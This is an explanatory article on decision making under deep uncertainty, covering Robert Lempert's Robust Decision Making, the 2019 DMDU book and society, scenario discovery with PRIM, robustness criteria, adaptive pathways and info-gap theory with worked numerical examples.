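# Robert Lempert and Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty: the book, the society and the methods

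## Deep uncertainty, the 2019 book and its society

Decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) is a family of methods for choosing policies when nobody can produce a forecast that everyone involved would accept. Analysts have used it mostly on slow, expensive public decisions such as flood defences and water supply. They run a plan through many possible futures in a computer model and look for the conditions in which it fails, instead of forecasting the future and picking the best plan for that forecast.

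Robert Lempert developed one of the main methods and co-wrote the usual definition of the problem. He has a doctorate in applied physics from Harvard, and is a principal researcher at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, and a professor at its School of Public Policy. According to his RAND staff profile, *Robert J. Lempert*, he was the long-time director of RAND's Pardee Center, which works on long-range policy, and the first president of the field's professional society.

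### What makes uncertainty deep

The definition dates from 2003, when Lempert and his co-authors Steven Popper and Steven Bankes published *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. The editors of the field's standard text, Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, quote it in their preface. A situation is deeply uncertain when experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things:

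- "the appropriate models to describe the interactions among a system's variables" (for a coastal town, how tides, storms and river flow combine to cause a flood)
- the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models (how likely each rate of sea-level rise is)
- "how to value the desirability of alternative outcomes" (how much wetland the town would give up to save a street of houses)

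In chapter 1 the same editors cite the same 2003 book for a different list: the external context of the system, how the system works and where its boundaries lie, and which outcomes matter and how much. This list doesn't mention probabilities. A planner who can list every plausible rate of sea-level rise, but cannot say how likely each one is, clearly faces deep uncertainty under the preface's wording. Under chapter 1's wording, it depends on what counts as not knowing the context. The editors also add a source of deep uncertainty that isn't in the preface: actions that people take over time in response to events they could not predict. The DMDU Society, the field's professional association, uses a definition that includes both the probabilities and these actions over time. The preface's version is probably the clearest of the three, because it separates the model from the probabilities,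 and most of the later arguments are about the probabilities.

All these wordings combine ignorance and disagreement, which can occur separately. Glaciologists might all agree that they do not know how fast an ice sheet will break up. People might also accept the same physics and cost estimates but disagree about whether to flood farmland to protect a town. Research may reduce the ignorance, but it will do little to settle the disagreement about farmland. A lone decision maker can also deal with ignorance by using a personal best guess, whereas a group has to decide whose guess to use. Climate policy involves both ignorance and disagreement. Marchau and colleagues report that many people think uncertainty about emissions rules out reliable probabilities for future climates, while others reply that if experts decline to give probabilities, non-experts will invent worse ones.

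The "or" in the definition makes it wide enough to cover almost any contested public project, because the people involved value the outcomes differently. In practice it matters more whether the uncertainty is large enough to change which plan looks best.

The editors also sort uncertainty into levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. At level 1, the future is clear enough that past data can serve as a guide. At level 2, analysts can attach probabilities to the alternatives. Level 3 covers a handful of plausible futures without probabilities, as is usual in scenario planning. Deep uncertainty begins at level 4, where either there are many plausible futures and no way to weigh them, or people know only that they do not know the future. This fits the preface a little awkwardly, because experts who cannot supply probabilities for three scenarios already meet its definition of deep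 uncertainty. The line at level 4 therefore seems to mark the point where a few scenarios no longer adequately summarize the possible futures.

The editors' example of the danger of ignoring uncertainty is the Channel Tunnel, the rail link between England and France. Most forecasts of its passenger numbers left out competition from low-cost airlines and the ferry operators' response on price, which led to a large overestimate of the tunnel's revenue. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still did not carry the predicted number of passengers, and in 2017 the figure for all services was about 21 million. The forecasters had in effect treated the problem as level 1 or 2, although the list of competitors was not settled. The example illustrates overconfidence very well but deep uncertainty less well, because an analyst could have foreseen a price cut by the ferries and put a rough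 probability on it. Still, a wider margin of error around each forecast would not have helped much, because most of them left out the same rivals.

### Agreeing on assumptions or agreeing on decisions

The textbook way of choosing under uncertainty needs all three of the things that deep uncertainty takes away. It ranks strategies by expected utility, which is the average value of a strategy's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A strategy here is a plan under test, and may include rules for changing course later. A future is one full set of assumptions about everything the decision maker does not control. If $p(f)$ is the probability of future $f$, and $u(s,f)$ is the value of what happens when strategy $s$ meets that future, then

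$$EU(s) = \sum_f p(f)\,u(s,f)$$

and the planner picks the strategy with the highest total. Working out what happens when $s$ meets $f$ takes a model, and putting a value on it takes some agreement about what is good.

Suppose a coastal town must choose between a low sea wall and a high one, and scores the results like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Sea rises slowly | Sea rises fast |
|---|---|---|
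| Low wall | 100 | 20 |
| High wall | 70 | 60 |

Let $p$ be the probability of a fast rise. The low wall's expected utility is $100 - 80p$ and the high wall's is $70 - 10p$. An engineer who puts $p$ at 0.2 gets 84 for the low wall and 68 for the high one. A resident who puts it at 0.6 gets 52 and 64, and wants the high wall.

The traditional approach, often called "predict, then act", requires these two to agree on $p$ before anyone can recommend a wall. They may never agree. Each can see which wall a given value of $p$ would favor, so each has a reason to argue for the value that supports the wall they prefer. Lempert (2025) argues more broadly, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, that in complex and deeply uncertain conditions, policy analysis that relies on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

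DMDU analysts reverse the order, starting with the walls and asking at what probability the better choice changes. The two totals are equal when $p = 3/7$, or about 0.43, so the engineer and the resident need only agree on whether the chance of a fast rise is above or below 43%. They might also find that a third option, a low wall on foundations that could carry a higher one later, does well enough in either case that they no longer need to settle the disagreement. The parties try to agree on a decision and discuss only the assumptions that would change it.

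Real problems have many uncertain inputs and no simple equation to solve for the crossing point. Analysts therefore use exploratory modelling, which means running a model under many sets of assumptions without treating any run as a prediction. Jan Kwakkel of Delft University of Technology explains in the DMDU Society's *Managing deep uncertainty* (2017) that each run is a "what-if" experiment, showing how the system would behave if its assumptions were correct. A single run is not very informative, so analysts work with the whole set. They can sample across it, using designed experiments and sensitivity analysis, or use optimisation algorithms to search for the combinations of assumptions under which the plan performs worst. Then they revise the plan and test it again.

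Alongside exploratory modelling, Kwakkel describes adaptive planning and what he calls joint sense-making. In adaptive planning, planners design a plan to change as events unfold and decide beforehand what to watch for. In joint sense-making, Kwakkel would have the parties look first at the trade-offs across all the futures and work out their preferences as they go. In a conventional analysis, the parties agree in advance on probabilities and on how to combine competing objectives, and the analyst then gives them a ranking.

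These methods still depend on judgement about assumptions. Somebody chooses the model and the range over which each input varies, and a future that nobody thought to include goes untested. A Channel Tunnel study of ten thousand futures would have been no better than the planners' actual studies if none of those futures included cheap airlines. The final question, whether the conditions for failure are likely enough to worry about, is also about probability, although it is much narrower. The case for reversing the order rests largely on the belief that people will agree more easily on this narrower question, which is a claim about group behaviour that modelling cannot establish.

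### The book

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty: From Theory to Practice* is an open-access book from Springer, listed at 407 pages in RAND's catalogue. Its four editors were Vincent Marchau, who held a chair at Radboud University in Nijmegen; Warren Walker, an emeritus professor at Delft with more than forty years' experience as an analyst and project leader at RAND; Pieter Bloemen, chief strategic officer of the Delta Programme, the Dutch national programme for flood protection and fresh water; and Popper, Lempert's co-author from 2003 and a senior economist at RAND. Radboud, RAND, Delft and the Dutch water research institute Deltares paid for the publication. The editors produced it under the auspices of the DMDU Society and present it as the first synthesis of work on designing policies under deep uncertainty.

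Marchau and colleagues divide the book into four parts, on approaches, applications, implementation and synthesis. Part I has a chapter on each of five approaches. Lempert wrote the one on Robust Decision Making (RDM), in which analysts stress-test strategies over many futures and repair the weak points. In dynamic adaptive planning, planners start from a basic plan, choose signposts (trends or events to monitor) that may show the plan must change, and plan how to respond if it must. Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP) maps sequences of actions and the conditions for switching between them. Info-gap decision theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim of the Technion in Israel, favours the option that can tolerate the largest error in the best estimate and still meet a required result. Engineering options analysis puts a value on flexibility in a design, such as foundations strong enough for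 extra storeys that the owner may never need.

The people who developed these methods wrote most of the chapters about them. Part I is therefore a good guide to what each method's developer intends but less useful for finding its failures, although each chapter does cover challenges for improvement. The applications in Part II come from largely the same group. Marjolijn Haasnoot of Deltares is the lead author of the DAPP chapter and a co-author of its application, and Richard de Neufville of MIT has the same roles for engineering options analysis. Three of the four authors who applied RDM worked at RAND. Info-gap is the exception, since two researchers at American national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, wrote its application.

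Most of the practical material concerns water, climate or transport. Of the eight chapters in Parts II and III, four have one of these subjects in their titles: water planning and climate policy, "intelligent speed adaptation" for cars, decision support for climate change, and the Dutch delta. A fifth, which three staff members of the Greater Wellington Regional Council helped to write, is about flood planning in New Zealand. The info-gap application is unusual in that it deals with the design of a mechanical latch. No chapter title mentions health, defence or artificial intelligence. The selection is unsurprising, since Deltares and the Delta Programme had an obvious interest in water, but it means that most of the field's worked experience comes from problems with good physical models. For example, hydrologists mostly agree about how a given amount of rain will affect a reservoir, even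 though they may disagree about future rainfall.

### The society

Researchers and practitioners first met at the World Bank in 2013, before the society existed. About 100 of them came to the third workshop, in Delft in November 2015, where they endorsed the launch of a Society for Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty. An election in December chose officers for a one-year term. The workshop's theme was "From Theory to Practice", later the subtitle of the book. *Report from the Third workshop on Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, by Haasnoot, Lawrence and colleagues (2016), describes participants' discussion of why practice lagged behind theory. They blamed political resistance, short-termism and institutional inertia, among other things. A panel of practitioners and scientists from Indonesia, Bangladesh, Benin, Vietnam and the World Bank raised a more basic obstacle, a shortage of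 people, data and models.

When the members met in Washington a year later, The Texas Tribune's *Conference addresses decision-making in uncertain times* (2016) described them as a new group concerned with water, energy and food. The DMDU Society held its first training day at that meeting, and training has remained a large part of its work. It also circulates new papers and job notices, and gives awards for published research, influence on policy and service. Its stated remit is wider than the book's and includes health, defence, and social and economic well-being. The society was still small in late 2018, when it counted 105 ballots in the election that made Lempert president for 2019–2020 (DMDU Society, 2018). Its *People* page now lists Edmundo Molina-Perez of Tecnológico de Monterrey as president and Julie Rozenberg of the World Bank as vice-president.

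AI has been on the programme of both recent annual meetings. Loughborough University and University College London hosted the twelfth in London on 17–20 November 2025, under the title "Navigating a Fractured Future". In its call for papers, the DMDU Society listed the rapid emergence of AI among the disruptions facing decision makers, alongside climate change and geopolitical tension. It also asked how DMDU should incorporate AI into its methods, and what opportunities and risks that would bring.

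The thirteenth meeting took place in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, on 9–12 November 2026. The local station WBRZ covered the first day in *A four-day international conference hosted by The Water Institute kicked off* (2026). The Water Institute is an independent research organisation founded in 2011, after hurricanes and oil spills had devastated the Gulf Coast, so the meeting again had a link to water. The DMDU Society put "Artificial Intelligence and DMDU" first in its list of session themes, ahead of climate adaptation and coastal resilience, and described the rapid adoption of AI as one of the things changing policy makers' toolkit. It treated AI more as a tool for analysts and officials than as a policy problem on which to try the methods. The four key questions in The Water Institute's *DMDU Society Annual Meeting* are mostly about how to get institutions to adopt DMDU, as participants in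 Delft had asked eleven years earlier, and do not mention AI.

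## Robust Decision Making, Lempert's method

Lempert opens his chapter of the 2019 book with a quarrel at RAND over computer simulations of combat. In April 1982 Argentine troops landed on the Falkland Islands, and a British task force sailed for the South Atlantic. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the main fighting was still weeks away. RAND staff who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

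Lempert thinks the sceptics should have asked whether the models could have helped the British decide which forces to bring and how to use them. Britain won, but lost a ship to a missile attack that proved unexpectedly effective. An analyst who didn't know how accurate the missiles were could still have run the model with accurate and inaccurate ones to see how much the plan depended on their accuracy. Lempert adds that a perfect probability distribution over the outcomes would have been neither necessary nor sufficient for making these choices.

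The first half of that claim is easy to accept, because an admiral can't tell from a forecast of losses which ships to send. RDM depends on the second half, and the Falklands story offers little support for it, since nobody at RAND ran the test that Lempert prefers. His test is also harder to score than a forecast, which anyone can compare with the war that followed. To know whether a model improved a decision, one has to know what the commanders would have done without it. Lempert avoids this problem by judging decisions largely on how people reach them. Good decisions tend to come from people who state their goals, use the best evidence, weigh the trade-offs, consider several viewpoints and follow agreed rules.

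RDM combines four older practices. It scores each option in each future against explicit goals, as decision analysis does, but drops the single probability distribution and the search for an optimum. Its stress test comes from Assumption-Based Planning, which RAND developed to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners list the assumptions that would make a written plan fail if they were wrong, then ask which of those could prove wrong during the plan's lifetime. RDM also borrows from scenario planning, which summarises the future in a few contrasting stories without ranking them by likelihood, so that people can start from one they find believable before they face the others. Exploratory modelling provides the many model runs that connect the other three practices.

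### The five steps

RAND's work for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, shows how the steps fit together. In 2005 the agency planned to increase its groundwater use by 75% and its recycled water by 600%, without considering climate change. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND helped the agency revisit the plan, starting in 2007.

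The first step is framing. The parties sort the problem into a table called XLRM, after the letters for its four parts. For the Inland Empire it would look roughly like this:

| Part | Inland Empire |
|---|---|
| X: uncertainties outside the planner's control | Future climate, the cost of imported water, the use of water-saving technology |
| L: policy levers | More recycling, refilling aquifers, storing water from wet years, helping customers use less |
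| R: relationships, usually a computer model | A model of the region's water supply and demand |
| M: measures of performance | The cost of supplying water plus the cost of any shortages |

In the second step, analysts use the model to test each strategy in many futures. The strategies may come from an agency's existing plan, the public debate or an optimisation routine. RAND tested the 2005 plan in 200 futures, and it failed in about 120 of them. The agency had defined failure as a total cost at least 20% above the cost in its best-estimate future. A higher threshold would have produced fewer failures, so the number of failures is less informative than the pattern of futures in which the plan failed.

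In the third step, scenario discovery, analysts apply statistical algorithms to the model runs to find the conditions under which a strategy fails. RAND had varied six inputs and found that three mattered. The plan became too expensive only when all three of these happened together: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount of it reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imports more than expected. This gave the managers a single scenario to discuss instead of 200 runs.

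The fourth step is to compare strategies and their trade-offs. Analysts often plot which strategy does better as the failure scenario becomes more likely, to show people what they would have to believe to prefer one over another. One example is RAND's study of federal terrorism insurance, which Congress was deciding whether to renew in 2007. RAND varied 17 inputs and found that two mattered most to whether the programme saved taxpayers money: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for anyway. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues point out that almost any other assumption about compensation would have reversed this conclusion. They credit the analysis with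 a significant contribution to the debate. Congress renewed the programme, although it might have done so without the study.

In the fifth step the parties look for better strategies, usually adaptive ones with signposts and planned responses, and test those too. RAND tried a version of the Inland Empire plan that kept the same early actions but checked the gap between supply and demand every five years and added measures if the gap grew too large. This change alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with more early recycling and storage, which failed in 25 futures. Adopting every early measure at once would have eliminated almost all the failures, but it would have been harder to carry out. The comparison was rough because RAND had no good cost data for the extra measures and could only rank the plans by difficulty.

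### How an algorithm finds the failures

Most analysts do scenario discovery with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, still call the predominant algorithm. Each run is a point in a space that has one dimension for every uncertain input, and the analyst marks it as a success or a failure. PRIM searches for a "box", meaning a set of ranges for some of the inputs, that contains a high share of failures. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, explain the search, which goes like this:

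1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. List the slices that could come off. For a numerical input these are the runs with the highest values and the runs with the lowest. For an input with categories, each category is a slice.
3. Remove the slice that leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
4. Repeat, keeping a record of every box along the way.

The method is "patient" because it normally removes only a little at a time. It can also add slices back at the end if that improves the box. The analyst then chooses one box from the record, using two ratios:

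$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{all failures}} \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{all runs in the box}}$$

The analyst also wants a box with few conditions, so that people can understand it. These aims conflict, as shown by the data that Benjamin Bryant and Lempert used to introduce the method in 2010. They had tested a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, and 89 of the 882 runs were failures, meaning that costs were unacceptably high. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench, repeats the analysis. PRIM ends with a box of 45 runs, all of them failures, but this box covers only half of the failures and needs six conditions. An earlier box, simplified by hand, needs three: a limited supply of cheap biomass, a high price for biomass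 beyond that supply, and fuel demand that responds weakly to price. It contains 95 runs, of which 68 are failures, so its coverage is 76% and its density 72%. Analysts would usually prefer this box because people can remember its conditions and it contains most of the failures.

The 72% is the share of runs within the box in which the policy fails, and it depends on how the analysts sampled the inputs there. It is not the probability that the policy will fail when those conditions hold.

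PRIM can also miss the best box because it makes the best available cut at each step. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, warn that such a search can get stuck on a box that no single cut improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. PRIM's boxes have sides parallel to the input axes, so they fit badly when failure depends on, say, the ratio of two costs. Ter Horst and colleagues tried an algorithm that makes slanted cuts, but it did not outperform PRIM.

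### What counts as robust

Lempert defines a robust strategy as one that performs well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of plausible futures. To apply this, somebody has to decide what "well" and "wide" mean. He draws on four traditional rules for choosing without probabilities. One of them, like many RDM analyses, uses regret, which is how far a strategy falls short, in a given future, of the best strategy for that future. In the notation of the expected utility formula,

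$$r(s,f) = \max_{s'} u(s',f) - u(s,f)$$

Suppose a planner has three strategies and four futures, with these invented scores:

| Strategy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | 50 | 15 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The best scores in the four futures are 100, 95, 60 and 50. A's regrets are therefore 0, 0, 10 and 35, B's are 20, 20, 0 and 10, and C's are 50, 45, 10 and 0. The rules then give different answers:

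| Rule | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wald: the best worst case | $\max_s \min_f u(s,f)$ | C (50) |
| Savage: the smallest maximum regret | $\min_s \max_f r(s,f)$ | B (20) |
| Laplace: the best average, with all $n$ futures weighted equally | $\max_s \frac{1}{n}\sum_f u(s,f)$ | A (65) |
| Hurwicz: a weighted mix of best and worst cases | $\max_s [\alpha \max_f u(s,f) + (1-\alpha)\min_f u(s,f)]$ | depends on $\alpha$ |

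The weight $\alpha$ in Hurwicz's rule runs from 0 for a complete pessimist to 1 for a complete optimist. Here the rule selects C when $\alpha$ is below 0.25, B when it is between 0.25 and about 0.56, and A when it is higher.

RDM analysts commonly use some form of the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in 1962. The original version selects the strategy that scores highest in the most futures, which here is A, the best in two of the four. Lempert and his colleagues often count the futures in which regret stays below a threshold $\tau$ instead:

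$$\max_s \; \#\{f : r(s,f) \le \tau\}$$

This still compares each option with the alternatives, but the worst case alone doesn't decide the choice. With a threshold of 20, B passes in all four futures and A in three, so B is the robust choice. With a threshold of 10, A still passes in three but B and C pass in only two, so A is the robust choice.

So whether a strategy is "robust" depends on the measure, and each of the three strategies here is robust under at least one. Lempert accepts that no criterion is best in all circumstances, and writes that the parties should choose one as part of framing the problem. That is reasonable for a method meant to help people think about what they want. A town that must keep its hospital running has good reason to care about the worst case, whereas an investor with many projects may not. But the parties return to the framing after they have seen results,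 and by then each may know which measure favours the strategy they like. The earlier argument over probabilities could easily become an argument over thresholds, so it would be prudent to report how the choice of strategy changes under several measures.

A strategy's regret also depends on which other strategies are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a strategy D that scores 0 in the first three futures and 95 in the fourth. Of the rules in the table, only an optimistic version of Hurwicz would come close to choosing D. But adding D raises the best score in the fourth future to 95, which raises B's maximum regret to 55 and leaves C's at 50. Savage's rule now selects C over B, although the scores of B and C have not changed.

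### Carrots and sticks

Lempert's chapter uses an early climate study as its example. In standard economics, a carbon price is the most efficient way to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and subsidies for clean technology are wasteful unless a market failure is holding the technology back. Subsidies are still popular with governments. In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked when it makes sense to add a subsidy to a carbon tax.

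They built an agent-based model, which simulates many individual decision makers whose choices affect one another. Each agent produces goods and chooses an energy technology with high, medium or low emissions, such as coal, gas or solar. The agents differ in how they weigh cost against performance and how much they dislike risk. They do not know how well a new technology would work for them, but can learn by asking others who have used it. The technology may also become cheaper as more agents adopt it. Early adopters therefore help later ones but receive nothing in return. A simple model of the world economy calculates economic growth from the energy costs and climate damage.

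In his chapter, Lempert counts 30 uncertain inputs to the model. Robalino and Lempert took ranges for them from the economic literature and required the model to reproduce the energy market and emissions of 1995. They also ruled out any future in which a technology went from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years, faster than energy technologies had historically spread. A search algorithm then looked for sets of inputs that met these constraints while differing as much as possible, and found 1,611, each representing one future. Emissions in the middle of the 21st century varied by up to a factor of ten across these futures.

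The chapter compares four strategies: no action, taxes only, subsidies only, and both combined. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, but dropped back to its starting level if the world economy shrank. The subsidy paid 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended permanently once that technology had more than half the market, or if its market share had not reached 20% after 15 years. Both policies were adaptive, although their settings were the best for a single average future.

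The taxes-only and combined strategies consistently did better than the other two. To separate them, the study compared their regret, measured in the present value of world economic output, while varying the five inputs that seemed to matter most. These were the damage from climate change and four factors in how technology spreads: how fast costs fall with use, how quickly agents learn from one another, how much they dislike risk, and how widely their preferences vary. Taxes alone did best when the damage was small and there was little to slow the spread of technology. In most other cases the combined strategy did best. Its regret was fairly small where taxes alone did better, while taxes alone had relatively large regret where the combined strategy did better.

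Differences between the agents mattered because a subsidy works mainly on those already close to adopting, whose experience and purchases then make adoption easier for the rest. If all the agents have the same preferences, there is no such group, and the tax alone is better.

Robalino and Lempert concluded that a policymaker who sees about a one in three chance (odds of 1:2) that these wider benefits are important should prefer the combination. To get that figure, they put the four technology inputs on a scale of six values, treated only the lowest as a world without such benefits, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other five. Somebody who expected the benefits to be small would therefore need different odds.

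Finally, they had a computer search for futures that contradicted the conclusion, also varying the inputs they had so far held fixed. Lempert writes in his chapter that the search ran for most of the time it took to write the paper and found no plausible counter-examples. According to the original paper, however, the search covered about 5,000 points and found further cases in which taxes alone were better: when agents learned nothing from each other, when they learned a little but all had the same preferences, and when energy costs had no effect on economic growth. At some other points the results varied so much from run to run that the simulations could not show which strategy was better. The exceptions are narrow, and the first two fit the explanation the study had already given, so the conclusion still holds.

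A search like this varies the model's inputs but not its equations. In a footnote, Robalino and Lempert mention an earlier version in which climate damage depended on each year's emissions instead of the carbon dioxide accumulated in the atmosphere. Its results were less favourable to the combined strategy, and no search over the inputs would have revealed that difference. Robalino and Lempert also write that their account of how agents learn is almost certainly a poor picture of real networks, and that they could not tie it to data. They had better evidence on falling costs. A cost decline about one sixth as strong as the estimate for gas turbines was enough to justify a subsidy, provided the agents varied and disliked risk. The study therefore gives reasonable support for including some subsidy, but does not show how large it should be.

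### Costs, framing and missing evaluations

Lempert admits that building the models often costs too much for the people who might use them. He suggests an "RDM-lite", with quick models built from expert judgement or together with the participants. Computing power still limits the more ambitious versions, in which an algorithm searches for the best strategies across several goals. With a realistic model, the search can take thousands of runs in each of thousands of futures.

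He also says that researchers do not yet know when the loop of testing and revising leads to the same answer regardless of the initial framing, and when the answer depends on that framing. This is a serious gap because the framing includes the model, the ranges, the list of strategies and often the definition of robustness. Two teams could follow all five steps correctly and recommend different plans to the same town.

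The chapter cites a few laboratory and field evaluations of RDM and calls for many more. Lempert wants people to judge models by whether they improve decisions, so such evaluations are the evidence he most needs. The Inland Empire and terrorism insurance examples show that RDM can change what people discuss, but RAND did both analyses and also wrote the account of their success. Lempert listed the same three gaps in almost the same words six years later in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, a chapter in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Research* (2025), edited by Mearns, Forest and colleagues.

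## Adaptive pathways and info-gap compared with Lempert's method

RAND removed most of the failures in the Inland Empire plan by adding one rule for changing course later. RDM encourages analysts to look for such rules but has no standard way to write them down. Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP), which Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues developed in Dutch water management, provides one. A DAPP plan is a sequence of actions, with a stated condition for moving from each one to the next. Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019), in *Supporting DMDU*, call this "dynamic adaptivity". Their term for the approach in most RDM studies is "protective adaptivity", in which planners adopt a main plan and keep contingency actions in reserve in case it starts to fail.

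### Tipping points and pathways

DAPP is built around the adaptation tipping point, which is the condition at which an action stops meeting its goal. Suppose the coastal town from the sea wall example has three possible defences (the numbers are again invented):

| Defence | Stops working when the sea has risen | Date if it rises 0.5 cm a year | Date if it rises 1 cm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 40 cm | Year 80 | Year 40 |
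| Low wall, later raised | 80 cm | Year 160 | Year 80 |
| Barrier across the estuary | 150 cm | Year 300 | Year 150 |

The tipping points are heights, so people who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on them and differ only about when the sea will reach them.

Planners then draw a pathways map, which looks like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, with links to the actions that could replace it. The town could build the low wall, raise it and eventually add the barrier. It could also go straight from the low wall to the barrier, or build the barrier now, which might mean paying upfront for 300 years of protection. Planners compare these routes on cost and side effects, and look for a first action that keeps the good ones open. A low wall on weak foundations would save money now, but the town couldn't raise it later.

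The town also needs to know when to act. Its signpost is the measured sea level, and its trigger is the level at which work on the next defence must begin. If the tipping point is $L$, the sea rises at rate $r$ and the work takes $t$ years, the trigger is

$$T = L - rt$$

If raising the wall takes ten years, the trigger is 35 cm in the slow future and 30 cm in the fast one. A cautious town would use 30 cm. If the sea then rose slowly, work would start in year 60 and finish in year 70, ten years before the town needed it. That is a modest drawback for a plan that doesn't require knowing the rate in advance, but if the sea rose faster than 1 cm a year, the work would still finish too late.

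Under DAPP, events determine when a plan changes. Kwakkel and Haasnoot contrast this with planned adaptation, in which officials review a policy at set times, such as every five years. The adaptive version of the Inland Empire plan was closer to planned adaptation because it had regular checks.

Triggers work best when the signpost changes steadily and is easy to measure. Sea level is a good signpost, but river floods are much harder to use. If a flood of a certain size has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the chance of seeing none in 30 years is about 74%. If climate change doubled the annual risk to 2%, that chance would still be about 55%. A council that relied on floods to detect the change could easily wait for decades, so it would need to watch something else, such as rainfall or new climate projections.

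The New Zealand chapter of the 2019 book, led by Judy Lawrence, is about such a river, the Hutt, which runs through the city of Lower Hutt, near Wellington. The regional council had to choose flood defences without knowing how much climate change would increase the floods. Its staff first tried out pathways planning in a simulation game, then used DAPP for the river. They combined it with real options analysis, which puts a money value on being able to wait and normally needs probabilities to do so. The combination makes sense because a pathways map shows which choices stay open but not how much it is worth paying to keep them open. Kwakkel and Haasnoot describe two studies, by Gersonius and colleagues in 2015 and by Buurman and Babovic in 2016, that compared real options analysis with tipping points or with DAPP. Both studies also favoured using the approaches together.

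The case is good evidence that a council can use DAPP on a real decision, but weaker evidence that DAPP led to a better one, since council staff and one of the method's developers helped write the account. No one can know yet whether the triggers will work, because that depends on what future councils do when the river reaches them.

### Info-gap and the best estimate

Info-gap decision theory starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before an option fails. The analyst first sets a required result. The analyst then draws a range around the estimate and widens it until the worst result within the range falls short. If $\tilde u$ is the estimate of an uncertain quantity $u$, and $h$ is the largest fractional error under consideration, the range is

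$$U(h) = \{u : |u - \tilde u| \le h\tilde u\}$$

The robustness of option $d$ is the largest $h$ at which its worst result still meets the requirement $r_c$:

$$\hat h(d) = \max\{h : \min_{u \in U(h)} r(d,u) \ge r_c\}$$

where $r(d,u)$ is what the option pays when the true value is $u$. Ben-Haim's rule is to prefer the option with the larger $\hat h$.

In an invented case, the best estimate of $u$ is 10. Option P yields $10u$ and option Q yields $40 + 4u$, so at the best estimate P yields 100 and Q yields 80. Both yield least when $u$ is at the bottom of its range, $10(1-h)$.

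| Option | Worst result for error $h$ | Error tolerated if 60 is required | Error tolerated if 70 is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $100 - 100h$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Q | $80 - 40h$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Somebody who needs 60 should choose Q, which still delivers it if the true value is 5, 50% below the estimate. Somebody who needs 70 should choose P, because the ranking reverses at a requirement of about 66.7, where each option tolerates an error of one third. As with the 43% in the sea wall example, people who disagree about the exact requirement can still agree on the option if their requirements are all above 66.7 or all below it.

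If the planner requires 100, P tolerates no error, and neither does Q if the planner requires 80. Ben-Haim draws the general lesson that an option has no robustness for the result that the best estimate predicts. To get some protection against error, a planner must accept less than the predicted result.

He also measures good surprises by "opportuneness", the smallest error that would make an especially good result possible. For a payoff of 120, $u$ must be 20% above the estimate with P and 100% above it with Q. P is therefore the better option for somebody hoping for a windfall, even if Q is the safer way to get 60.

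Q tolerates an error of 0.5 and P only 0.4, but these figures don't measure how likely either error is. When several inputs are uncertain, the analyst must also decide how quickly each range widens compared with the others. A 10% error in rainfall and a 10% error in the price of imported water may not be equally plausible, and treating them alike could change the ranking.

### Sniedovich's objection

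Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher associated with the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap since 2006. In *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022), a review of Ben-Haim's chapter, he mainly objects that info-gap is a local test, which examines the neighbourhood of the estimate and stops at the first failure. Under deep uncertainty, the estimate may be little more than a wild guess, and nobody has grounds for thinking the truth is near it. An option could then be robust around the estimate and fail almost everywhere else.

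For example, suppose $u$ could be anywhere from 0 to 20 and the estimate is again 10. Option V fails only when $u$ is between 11 and 12, while option W succeeds only when $u$ is between 8 and 12. Info-gap ranks W higher because W tolerates an error of 0.2 and V only 0.1, even though V succeeds across 95% of the range and W across only 20%. If the estimate were 14, W would fail at the estimate itself and info-gap would rank V higher.

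Other researchers share this concern. Sniedovich (2022), *Review 1-2022*, quotes a 2018 comparison of robustness measures in which McPhail and colleagues left out info-gap because they considered a local measure unsuited to deep uncertainty. He also quotes Hayes and colleagues, who in 2013 warned ecologists about info-gap's sensitivity to the initial estimate, among other problems. Even the 2019 book's editors describe info-gap in their introduction as using a local robustness model, though they still present it as a method for deep uncertainty. Sniedovich complains that neither of the book's two info-gap chapters deals with the issue.

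Sniedovich also argues that info-gap is an old idea under a new name. Engineers and mathematicians had long used the "radius of stability", the size of the largest disturbance a system can absorb in every direction. He says that info-gap's robustness is the same measure and a form of Wald's rule of choosing the option with the best worst case.

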